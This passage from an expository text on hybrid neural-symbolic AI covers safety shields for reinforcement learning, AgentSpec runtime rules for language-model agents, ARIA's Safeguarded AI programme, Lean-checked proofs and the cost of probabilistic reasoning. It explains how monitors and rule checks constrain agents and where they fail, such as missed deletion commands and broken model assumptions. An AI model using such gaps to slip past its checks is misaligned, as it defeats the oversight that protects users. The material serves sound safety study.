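| 4 | 5 | forbids it |

The game matters more when an accident can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose cell 4 slopes so steeply that the robot slides into cell 5 whatever it does. The program now removes cell 4, and the shield has to forbid "right" from cell 2 as well. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

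The paper's worked example is a hot water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to two litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids the agent to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add six more. The program computed this limit, which was not written into the rules, from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

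A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Replacement also works for an agent that the hospital bought from a supplier and can't retrain. The shield then has to stay on permanently, since the agent may never learn to avoid the forbidden actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields block an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, it could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next.

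### A correct proof with a false assumption

Now suppose a wet floor occasionally carries the robot three cells. The shield still allows "right" from cell 2, so the robot can slide from there into the hazard at cell 5. The proof is still correct, but it only shows that a robot moving one or two cells at a time never reaches the hazard.

In Alshiekh's method, the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the agent wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out. The hospital's booking shield has the same limit, because it has data only on the appointments that staff have entered.

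Engineers can make the assumption more cautious, but the shield then blocks more actions. If the model allows for slips of three cells, the shield also forbids "right" from cell 2. If it allows for slips of four, the shield forbids "right" everywhere and the robot can never leave cell 1. The solver can't determine how far a robot might plausibly slide, so someone has to decide that.

### Shields in experiments

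Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in two small grid worlds, a simulated car driving around a block, the submarine video game Seaquest, and the water tank. Computing the shields for the grid worlds and the car took two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones in the grid worlds, the car and the tank, and about equally well in Seaquest. In one of the grid worlds, an agent trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the highest reward and learned no faster than an agent with neither.

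Some of the extra speed came from the learning setup. An agent could submit a ranked list of three actions, and the shield would pick the first safe one. The agent also learned from each rejected action, so it could learn about as many as four actions in one step. In the larger grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for the rejected ones found the best path.

The shields also had better information than they would usually have in real use. In the grid worlds, the model of the environment was exact. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The experiments are therefore good evidence that shields work when their assumptions hold, but they don't test how often those assumptions hold. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for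 a model their method's main downside. They argue that it is unavoidable, because if an action is safe in some situations and unsafe in others, the shield needs a model to distinguish them.

### Shields that use probabilities

A real robot might have to work out its position from a camera. Suppose an image network gives cell 2 a probability of 0.9 and cell 3 a probability of 0.1, and "right" is equally likely to move the robot one cell or two. Only a robot that starts in cell 3 could reach the hazard in one move, so

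risk = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

A strict shield would forbid "right" because cell 3 is possible. Cameras can rarely rule anything out completely, so a strict shield might forbid almost everything. A probabilistic shield can compare the risk with a limit instead. It would forbid "right" if the limit were 1% and allow it if the limit were 10%.

The shield also has to consider later moves. It can do this by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. If the shield knows the state s and looks k moves ahead, the smallest achievable risk is

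risk(s, k) = min Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, k − 1)

where the sum covers every possible next state s′ and the minimum is over the actions a. The risk is 1 in the hazard cell. When no moves are left, it is 0 everywhere else. As with Ctrl-G, the program starts from the end and works backwards. Marra and colleagues warn that longer horizons can make the computation much more expensive.

Another type of shield changes how likely the agent is to choose each action:

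new probability ∝ agent's probability × chance of staying safe

If the agent's policy assigned probability 0.8 to moving right and 0.2 to staying, the products would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The agent would still move right 79% of the time. This shield mainly reduces very dangerous choices and has little effect on slightly dangerous ones. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work on probabilistic shields and on shields for agents that can observe only part of their environment.

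Even when each move's risk is limited, the total risk grows with the number of moves. An agent that takes a 1% risk on each of 100 moves has about a 63% chance of an accident (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Engineers who want a guarantee for a whole day's work therefore have to divide the total risk they allow among all the moves.

The probabilities are assumptions too. If the robot in the example is in cell 3 four times out of ten, the risk is 20%, not the 5% the shield calculated. An image network that reports pedestrians as red lights would undermine a probabilistic shield as badly as a strict one.

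### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent might use a bank account, an inbox and a programming environment in the same afternoon, which is far more than anyone can model as a game. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, do without the game and check one step at a time. Their rules have a trigger, a condition and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger  Transfer
check    !is_to_family_member
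enforce  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent makes a bank transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it asks the user to approve the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or ask the language model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider is the weakest option because it relies on the model's judgement.

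This rule is easy to read, but its condition depends on `is_to_family_member`, an ordinary Python function that someone has to write. For a rule about deleting files, Wang and colleagues suggest a function that looks for a command such as `rm` in the agent's code. That function would miss code that deletes files with another command.

The researchers wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent and tested them on existing sets of risky requests and driving situations:

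| Agent | Rules | Risky cases | Result with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 25 | 750 | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run |
| Household robot | 12 | 250 | Completed no hazardous tasks |
| Self-driving car | 6 | 8 | Obeyed the law in all eight |

Wang and colleagues say they stopped over 90% of unsafe code, although 333 out of 422 is only 79%. The rate does exceed 90% if we exclude two categories in which the agent's code lacked the requested flaw, which seems fair because those programs had nothing to catch. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as how long a program takes. The rules flagged only 3 of those 25 programs.

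The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs by hand and found that 58 of them, about one in six, were also harmless. The code test contained only risky requests, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt a programmer's normal work. The household robot was tested on safe tasks too, and the rules reduced the share it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. Without the rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the category.

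One rule alone stopped 96 hazardous tasks. It lets the robot pour liquid only onto approved objects, such as houseplants. The rule takes effect just before the robot pours, so in one case the robot had already filled a mug with water and found the laptop when the rule stopped it. A shield that modeled how water spills might have kept the mug away from the laptop.

The program added very little delay. It took 1.4 milliseconds to load a rule and one to three milliseconds to check its conditions, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. These figures don't include the time a person takes to approve an action or a language model takes to reconsider one, which would usually be much longer.

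Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests. A hospital wouldn't have such a complete list of risks, so its rules would probably miss more. The researchers also asked OpenAI's o1 to write rules, and these caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. Some of o1's rules were too narrow, such as one that recognised only the files named in o1's examples as sensitive. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring.

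The paper reports inconsistent results for the rules that o1 wrote for the household robot. It gives a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, but also describes 95.6% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is the definition of recall. If the recall was 71.0%, the rules missed about three in ten hazards. Newer models would presumably write better rules, but someone would still have to check them.

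### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees for much more powerful systems. In 2023 Max Tegmark, whose group later built MIPS, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people can control advanced AI only if they can prove that it is safe. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a general framework that they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
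- a specification, which defines the effects that people would accept
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model

These correspond to the model, the rule and the game solver in Alshiekh's shield, but the world model might have to cover a power grid or a drug supply chain instead of a corridor. The guarantee is usually a limit on a probability. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme from May 2026, gives the example of a limit on how likely harm is compared with doing nothing:

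P(harm if the AI acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Suppose the daily chance of a blackout in the model of a power grid is 0.010% without the AI and at most 0.012% with it. The difference is at most 0.002 percentage points, so the AI passes if ε is 0.005 percentage points.

Proofs about such large systems would be too hard for people to find by hand, but an AI might find them. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. In the corridor, the proof could consist of a single formula, which engineers call a barrier function:

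B = robot's cell − 4.5

B is negative in cells 1 to 4 and positive in cell 5. If the robot starts in cell 1 and no permitted move can turn B from negative to positive, the robot never reaches the hazard. We can use the table of permitted moves to check that none of them does this, regardless of who came up with the formula. For a complicated controller, a neural network can search for a suitable function, and a small program can then check it. Ammann's thesis describes several kinds of proof that work this way.

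### Can anyone model the world and define harm?

The obvious objection is that the world is much harder to model than a corridor. Even a perfect proof says nothing about events that the model leaves out, and a model of an economy or an epidemic is bound to leave out a great deal. The most that anyone can conclude about the real world is

P(harm) ≤ proven limit + P(the model is wrong)

If the proven limit on the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, the total risk could still be about 1%. Improving the model would reduce that figure far more than improving the proof.

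Ammann's thesis contains two replies. One is that a model doesn't have to be more precise than human knowledge. It can give a range for an uncertain probability, and the proof can then cover the worst case in that range. This is reasonable, but a cautious enough model leaves the robot in the corridor stuck in cell 1, and a cautious enough model of a power grid might prevent the AI from doing anything useful.

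The other reply is to keep checking the model while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and a simpler backup controller can take over if they disagree. The monitor can detect the problem in time if the robot's first three-cell slip takes it from cell 1 to cell 4, but a first slip from cell 2 puts the robot in the hazard before the backup can take over. Monitoring therefore helps most when a model's errors cause small deviations before they cause a disaster.

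The specification is also hard to write, because nobody has a formula for harm to a person. The hospital can exactly define a double booking, but not whether a patient would have been better off with a different appointment. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Ammann treats this as an open problem. The programme seeks ways for the people affected to discuss acceptable risks, and tools that show them the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification.

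She accepts that as AI takes over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This could still be an improvement, because people can read and dispute an assumption more easily than a billion weights. But 1a3orn's argument about language models also applies here. A model that could predict every important way to harm people would need a huge amount of knowledge about people, and auditing it might be as hard as auditing a neural network.

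The case is stronger for narrow systems that people designed themselves. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers used software with machine-checked proofs, such as the seL4 microkernel, which forms the core of an operating system. Teams of testers repeatedly attacked it on real machines, including a manned helicopter, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. The assumption that a processor will follow its design is much easier to defend than the assumption that a hospital will follow its calendar. But the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software.

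### What ARIA's programme has delivered

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run since mid-2024 by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to help build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to develop quantitative guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

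In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper approach, and later moved that part's £18 million to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help.

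ARIA then made cybersecurity the main focus and dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects could finish. ARIA explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that the riskiest AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, added in May 2026 that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore gave up its original political goal before anyone had shown whether the mathematics could support it.

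By late 2026, the results were mostly preparatory work. ARIA said it was still building and testing its open-source toolkit. An application team working on drug supply chains had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models, and it was developing systems with industrial partners. The programme page did not report any AI already running a physical system under the kind of guarantee first proposed.

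The newest work is closer to HACMS than to modelling the whole world. Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

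## What is gained when a network proposes and an algorithm plans or checks?

A small program can check a robot's barrier function even if an untrusted network found it. Engineers divide the work the same way for mathematical proofs and many kinds of plan. An opaque network generates guesses, and a readable algorithm accepts or rejects them.

### AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its users write statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, they start with two known facts and a goal:

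```
known:  m = a + a
known:  n = b + b
goal:   find a number c with m + n = c + c
```

A user who suggests c = a + b is nearly done, because Lean can confirm the algebra. If the user suggests c = a · b instead, Lean reports an error because the algebra fails.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a neural network takes the place of Lean's user. The network takes the known facts and the goal as input and suggests next steps. A search algorithm tries the more promising ones, and after each step Lean reports either an error or what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, the proof is complete. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for complete proofs.

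Training the network required far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the *Nature* paper, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. People didn't have to supply the proofs, because Lean could check the network's attempts.

Readers can trust an accepted proof even if the network that found it is unreliable, because Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, has checked each step. Anyone who doubts the result can run the kernel again, though they still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, and the translation of the original problem into Lean. They can read the statement and every line of the proof, but they can't see why the network tried one step before another. They also learn very little when the search fails, because the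 statement may be false or the search may have missed a proof.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind (2024) described as the level of a silver medallist. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem in the competition. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature Asia (2025) adds that AlphaProof still has limitations with other kinds of difficult problems.

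AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine applies the rules of geometry until it can't deduce anything new. Many proofs need a point or line that isn't in the original diagram, so when the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests one and the engine starts again. Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The model might suggest D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. A reader can follow every deduction but can't find out why the model suggested D. A bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't make a false conclusion provable.

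### A language model and its critics

An algorithm can check plans in much the same way. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from the left peg to the right peg, using a middle peg for temporary storage. The player moves one disc at a time and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three discs and 15 for four.

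Suppose a language model proposes a plan in which disc 1 is the smallest. A checker works through the moves:

```
move 1: disc 1 to the right     allowed
move 2: disc 2 to the middle    allowed
move 3: disc 3 to the right     rejected: smaller disc 1 is there
```

The software sends the objection to the model, which proposes a new plan, and this repeats until a plan passes the check. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed this arrangement as a general scheme. It argues that language models can't plan reliably or check their own plans, but are useful sources of approximate knowledge and candidate plans. Separate programs, called critics, judge the candidates. As *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) explains, critics can test hard constraints, such as the rule about disc sizes, and soft ones, such as a preference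 for a certain style.

The guarantee covers only the hard constraints that someone has given a sound critic to check. For those constraints, a person can read the critic's rules, the errors it reports and the final plan, but not the model's reasoning in proposing that plan.

A classical planner can solve the Tower of Hanoi by itself, but it needs a complete description of the task and may take too long to find a plan when the task is large. A language model can suggest a plausible trip to Lyon without a formal model of France, and the critics can then check the budget and the train times. Kambhampati and colleagues think their scheme therefore escapes some of the limits of classical planners while keeping the guarantee of correctness. But the scheme can fail to produce any plan, because the critics can only reject what the model proposes.

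How often a critic receives a valid plan depends on the model. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the rules of the puzzle and pictures of the start and the goal, and asked each for 50 plans. GPT-5 produced 42 plans of the shortest possible length and 8 invalid ones. Two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and PaliGemma 3B, produced only invalid plans, so a critic would have rejected them all. If GPT-5's errors were independent and a critic allowed it three attempts, all three would fail only 0.4% of the time (0.16³). The errors probably aren't independent, since the 50 plans covered only five versions of the puzzle and GPT-5 may have failed repeatedly on the same one.

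The results weaken the claim that language models can't plan, at least for small puzzles, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The case for a critic still holds, because a robot that followed GPT-5's plans unchecked would start on an invalid plan about one time in six.

### The Tufts robot experiment

Duggan and colleagues also had a simulated robot arm do the puzzle with blocks instead of discs. They compared a hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written command and directly outputs the robot's movements.

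The hybrid works in three stages:

1. A neural network finds the blocks in the images from two cameras, and a second learned program estimates their positions.
2. A classical planner computes the sequence of moves.
3. Small neural networks control the arm for each move. They receive only the positions of the relevant blocks, measured from the gripper.

A person can read the plan and the rules used to make it. If a robot arm drops a block, they can see from the log which move failed, but not why, because the reason is hidden in the networks that located the block or moved the arm.

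The researchers tested two versions of π0. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received the shortest correct plan, one instruction at a time.

| Measure | π0 alone | π0 with a plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
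| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

The hybrid trained in 34 minutes, while each version of π0 took more than a day and a half. The training figures for π0 cover only its adaptation to this task, not the training of the original model, which took far more resources. Because that model can serve many other tasks, it would be unfair to count all of its training toward one puzzle.

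π0 with a plan, shown in the middle column, failed every game. It is also a hybrid, because a classical algorithm could supply every instruction it received. Its failure makes it hard to accept Marcus's claim, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, that the experiment is evidence that a symbolic planner generalises better than a network. Duggan and colleagues found the failure surprising and confirmed that the instructions were valid. They suspect that the version without a plan had partly memorised the three-block game.

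Most of the difference on three blocks may have nothing to do with planning. A three-block game takes seven moves, so a robot that completes each move with probability p, independently of the others, wins with probability p⁷:

| System | p | p⁷ | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 0.87 | 38% | 34% |
| π0 with a plan | 0.596 | 3% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 0.99 | 93% | 95% |

The real moves weren't independent, since π0 tended either to fail early or to finish the game. But the match is close enough to suggest that the hybrid won mainly because it was better at picking up and placing blocks. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute most of π0's failures to clumsy movements rather than a wrong sequence of moves.

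With four blocks, the same calculation gives π0 alone a 12% chance of finishing the 15 moves, but it never came close. It began with the first move of the three-block game, which is wrong for four blocks. The version with a plan was instructed to put the block in the middle but made the same mistake, and a planner can't help much if the network doesn't follow the plan.

### What the hybrid was given

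Duggan and colleagues say the hybrid learned the puzzle's rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking, without anyone specifying them. π0 had 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games, yet the hybrid appears to have done better.

But its 50 demonstrations came with extra information. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a person labels each demonstrated skill and compares pictures to identify which demonstrations start or end in the same state. This produces a map of states connected by moves, which π0 was not given. A solver then searches for the simplest set of planning rules that would produce the same map. The method assumes that the map is complete and free of errors, so any move missing from it is treated as forbidden. The map therefore implies the rule "never put a larger block on a smaller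 one", even though nobody wrote it down.

The hybrid had other advantages. A user gave it the start and the goal as symbols, and a separately trained detector found the blocks. These advantages are legitimate, since a factory that knows its procedures should use them, and comparing pictures takes much less skill than writing planning rules. But the result shows the value of the extra information and the specialised parts as well as the planner.

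π0 also had a possible handicap. Its official training software included a step that converts absolute positions into relative movements. The data already contained relative movements, but the researchers left the step on to match the published software. They say that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern, but they give no figures.

The experiment tests one vision-language-action model in simulation, on one puzzle that suits a planner unusually well. Marcus concedes that the hybrid is purpose-built. The 95% figure is also slightly odd, because the paper reports averages over 50 games per setting and 95% of 50 is 47.5 games.

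A robot can also solve the puzzle without named symbols. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) reports a system that learned from recordings of a robot arm moving the discs and then planned with its own learned model of what each action leads to. It completed the four-disc puzzle on a real arm. This supports the idea that explicit planning helps with long tasks, but people don't have to supply the planner's rules. However, a manager can't read the rule about disc sizes in the learned model, whereas she could in the hybrid from Tufts.

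### Proving the wrong statement

People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean before AlphaProof could begin. If they had mistranslated a problem, the system might have found a valid proof of a different statement.

Suppose the hospital wants to prove that its booking software never gives a clinic more bookings than it has slots. Someone writes this in Lean:

```
theorem never_overbooked (slots bookings : ℕ) :
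  slots - bookings ≥ 0
```

The symbol ℕ means that both quantities are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 20 − 25 equals 0. The statement is therefore true of every clinic, including one with 25 bookings for 20 slots, and Lean's kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof of it. The statement should be `bookings ≤ slots`, which Lean can't prove without facts about the software.

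Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. If a translator accidentally requires an appointment to be both before 9 a.m. and after 5 p.m., Lean can prove any statement about such appointments, because none can exist.

Ordinary language is often ambiguous as well. A hospital policy might say that "children and elderly patients who live far away get morning slots". This has at least two translations:

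```
morning  if  child or (elderly and far)
morning  if  (child or elderly) and far
```

Both are valid logic, and a solver can build a timetable that fully satisfies either one. If the hospital meant the first but the translator wrote the second, a child who lives next door may lose a morning slot, and the log will record the policy as the reason.

Language models make such mistakes often enough to matter. According to DAIR.AI's summary, AlphaProof's translator succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time. That was good enough for training, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a mathematical problem the network can practise on. It would be far too low for a hospital policy, because even with a perfect checker, the system would answer the wrong question in two cases out of five.

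Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a company's written policy into logic and tests a chatbot's answers against it. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a vendor's best case. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a checker that approves all 1,000 is 99% accurate but catches none of the errors. A hospital buying the service would need to know how many wrong answers it approves, how many correct ones it blocks, and whether the 99% figure accounts for errors in translating the policy.

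Solvers can help find some translation errors. The hospital could have a language model translate the policy several times and use a solver to check whether the versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the solver can produce a case where they give different results. For the two rules above, that case might be a four-year-old who lives nearby. A clerk who can't read logic can still say whether that child should get a morning slot. But if every translation contains the same mistake, the solver finds no difference and the clerk gets no case to review.

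As in Ammann's programme, people have to trust the specification rather than the proof. The proof that a clinic's software never overbooks might run to thousands of lines. The statement being proved may take only a few, although its definitions can add many more. Somebody who knows both Lean and the clinic has to read the statement and its definitions carefully. As Marra and colleagues point out, engineers also need to establish when guarantees about single components extend to the whole system, including the ordinary software around the model.

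### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. If each family has one main result, people have to check more than 200 main results by reading.

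Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, and the revisions included repaired proofs and corrected statements, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. A human referee can miss a wrong minus sign, but Lean's kernel rejects a step that doesn't follow. A formal library also records which results depend on which, so an error in one can't spread unnoticed to others.

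In August, two months before the October release, OpenAI published a smaller set of ten results that were easier to trust because each had a Lean proof that others could check again (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend, who thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts from October first. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified.

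Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he is concerned that some of the unverified majority contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Lean can confirm that a particular proof is valid, but only a list of the failures would show how often the model produces a valid proof.

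A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is new or important, and its argument may be hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript about one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. With a correct Lean proof of that result, he could be confident that it was true and still not understand why.

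## What do hybrids cost, and do stronger neural networks make them unnecessary?

The symbolic part of a hybrid is extra work, because someone has to write the rules and a computer has to run them. The hospital could want a hybrid for its performance, or because staff can read and change part of it. A stronger network could remove the first reason without affecting the second. If the hospital only wants performance, and next year's networks will book appointments just as well without the rules, it might do better to wait.

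### The cost of counting

Many of the classical algorithms described so far need little computation. AgentSpec checked its rules in a few milliseconds, and masking slowed a language model by 8%. Marra and colleagues point out that some solvers can reason about millions of variables. Exact probabilistic reasoning usually needs the most computation. DeepProbLog, for example, adds up the probabilities of every combination of digits that gives a certain sum.

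Suppose the hospital has 30 corridors, any of which might be blocked, and a porter has to get from a ward to an operating theatre. A computer can find one open route almost instantly. Computing the probability that at least one route is open is much harder, because there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of open and blocked corridors, and many of them leave a route open.

#P ("sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, where each solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Exact probabilistic reasoning is #P-hard because it is a weighted form of counting. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that training through the rules is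 equally hard, and that even a reliable approximation is intractable in the worst case.

For the sum of two one-digit numbers, a program that lists every possibility has to consider 10 × 10 = 100 combinations. For two four-digit numbers, which have eight digits in total, it has to consider 10⁸, or 100 million. Adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the total by 100, and training repeats the calculation for every example.

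Addition doesn't have to take this much computation. *Π-NeSy* (2025) notes that several hybrids represent all the possible sums, while others work through the columns one at a time, tracking the carry. A column has at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so two four-digit numbers need at most 800. A programmer who knows how addition works can use this method to avoid representing every possible sum. A hospital policy may have no such structure, and the hardness result makes it unlikely that any one shortcut would work for every policy.

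### Circuits

If the hospital uses the same rule many times, it can do most of the work in advance. Suppose a patient is urgent if they have suspected cancer or severe pain, and a network gives these independent probabilities c and p. A program can compile the rule into a circuit, a fixed set of additions and multiplications:

P(urgent) = c + (1 − c) · p

With c = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the answer is 0.6. The next patient needs only new values for c and p.

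Compiling the circuit is still #P-hard, and the result can be huge. In *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024), the circuit for addition grows from 776 nodes for one-digit numbers to about a million for three-digit numbers. The paper's method arranges the nodes in layers so that a graphics processor can compute a whole layer at once. Earlier researchers had thought circuits were too irregular for this hardware.

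The change cut one round of training on two-digit addition from 323 seconds in DeepProbLog to 1.25 seconds. On a task of finding paths across maps from the game Warcraft, the time for circuit calculations on 128 examples fell from 11.5 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds, less than the neural network itself took. The answers remain exact, but users still have to compile the circuit and have enough memory to store it.

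*Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) runs unmodified logic programs on graphics processors. Across eight applications, it was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop, an earlier framework, and over 100 times as fast in the best case. The gain was much smaller on Pathfinder, a task that involves determining whether dashed lines connect two dots, where training took 32 hours instead of 41.

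Lobster can also save computation by keeping only the most likely derivation of each fact. If two routes are independently open with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, but a program that keeps only the more likely route gives 0.5.

### Sampling

A program can also estimate a probability by guessing. For each image, it draws a digit according to the network's probabilities, then checks whether the digits give the correct sum.

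Sampling works worst at the start of training, when the network gives every digit about the same probability. If the correct sum is 3,916, only 3,917 of the 100 million combinations produce it, so the program needs about 25,500 draws on average to find one. In a test with four-digit numbers, Maene and colleagues found that sampled training signals became accurate only after about 700 steps of training with exact signals. By then the network had learned much of what it needed.

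They also tried a range of fast approximations on 33 logic problems that exact solvers could handle easily, and none reliably found good solutions. These problems came from solver competitions, so they may not be typical of the problems hybrids solve. But the results show that a fast approximation can still give a neural network a poor training signal.

*EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (2024) builds combinations that satisfy the rule by choosing one value at a time, and it can start again when two choices conflict. This avoids wasting most of the samples on wrong sums, although finding a valid combination may require a search.

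### Lazy search

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing combinations that a program can rule out together. If two four-digit numbers must add up to 3,916 but their last digits are 1 and 2, the sum would end in 3, not 6, so the program can discard all one million combinations of the other six digits without checking them.

The program can also stop early and report a limit on its error. Suppose it has found combinations with a total probability of 0.55 that give the right sum, and others with a total probability of 0.35 that don't. The remaining 0.10 has not been checked, so the true probability of the right sum lies between 0.55 and 0.65. If the program answers 0.60, it is off by at most 0.05.

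The table shows accuracy on sums of handwritten numbers and the average reasoning time per training example. A-NeSI, in the last row, replaces the exact calculation with a neural network.

| Method | Two-digit numbers | Four-digit numbers | Eight-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0%, 0.48 s | timed out | timed out |
| Lazy search, exact | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | timed out |
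| Lazy search, stopped early | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| A-NeSI | 88.5%, 0.03 s | 59.3%, 0.02 s | 70.2%, 0.01 s |

A-NeSI did better on eight-digit numbers than on four-digit ones because the researchers trained every method for longer on eight digits. Its creators had reported 92.6% on four-digit numbers with more training. The early-stopping search varied widely between runs on eight digits, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

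Stopping too early can ruin the training. When a network was trained to judge whether a 4 × 4 grid of digits was a valid Sudoku, a time limit of 0.08 seconds per example gave 88% accuracy. With 0.06 seconds, accuracy fell to 53%, about the same as guessing. The bounds were still correct, but they were presumably too wide for the network to learn much from them.

### A network that imitates the rules

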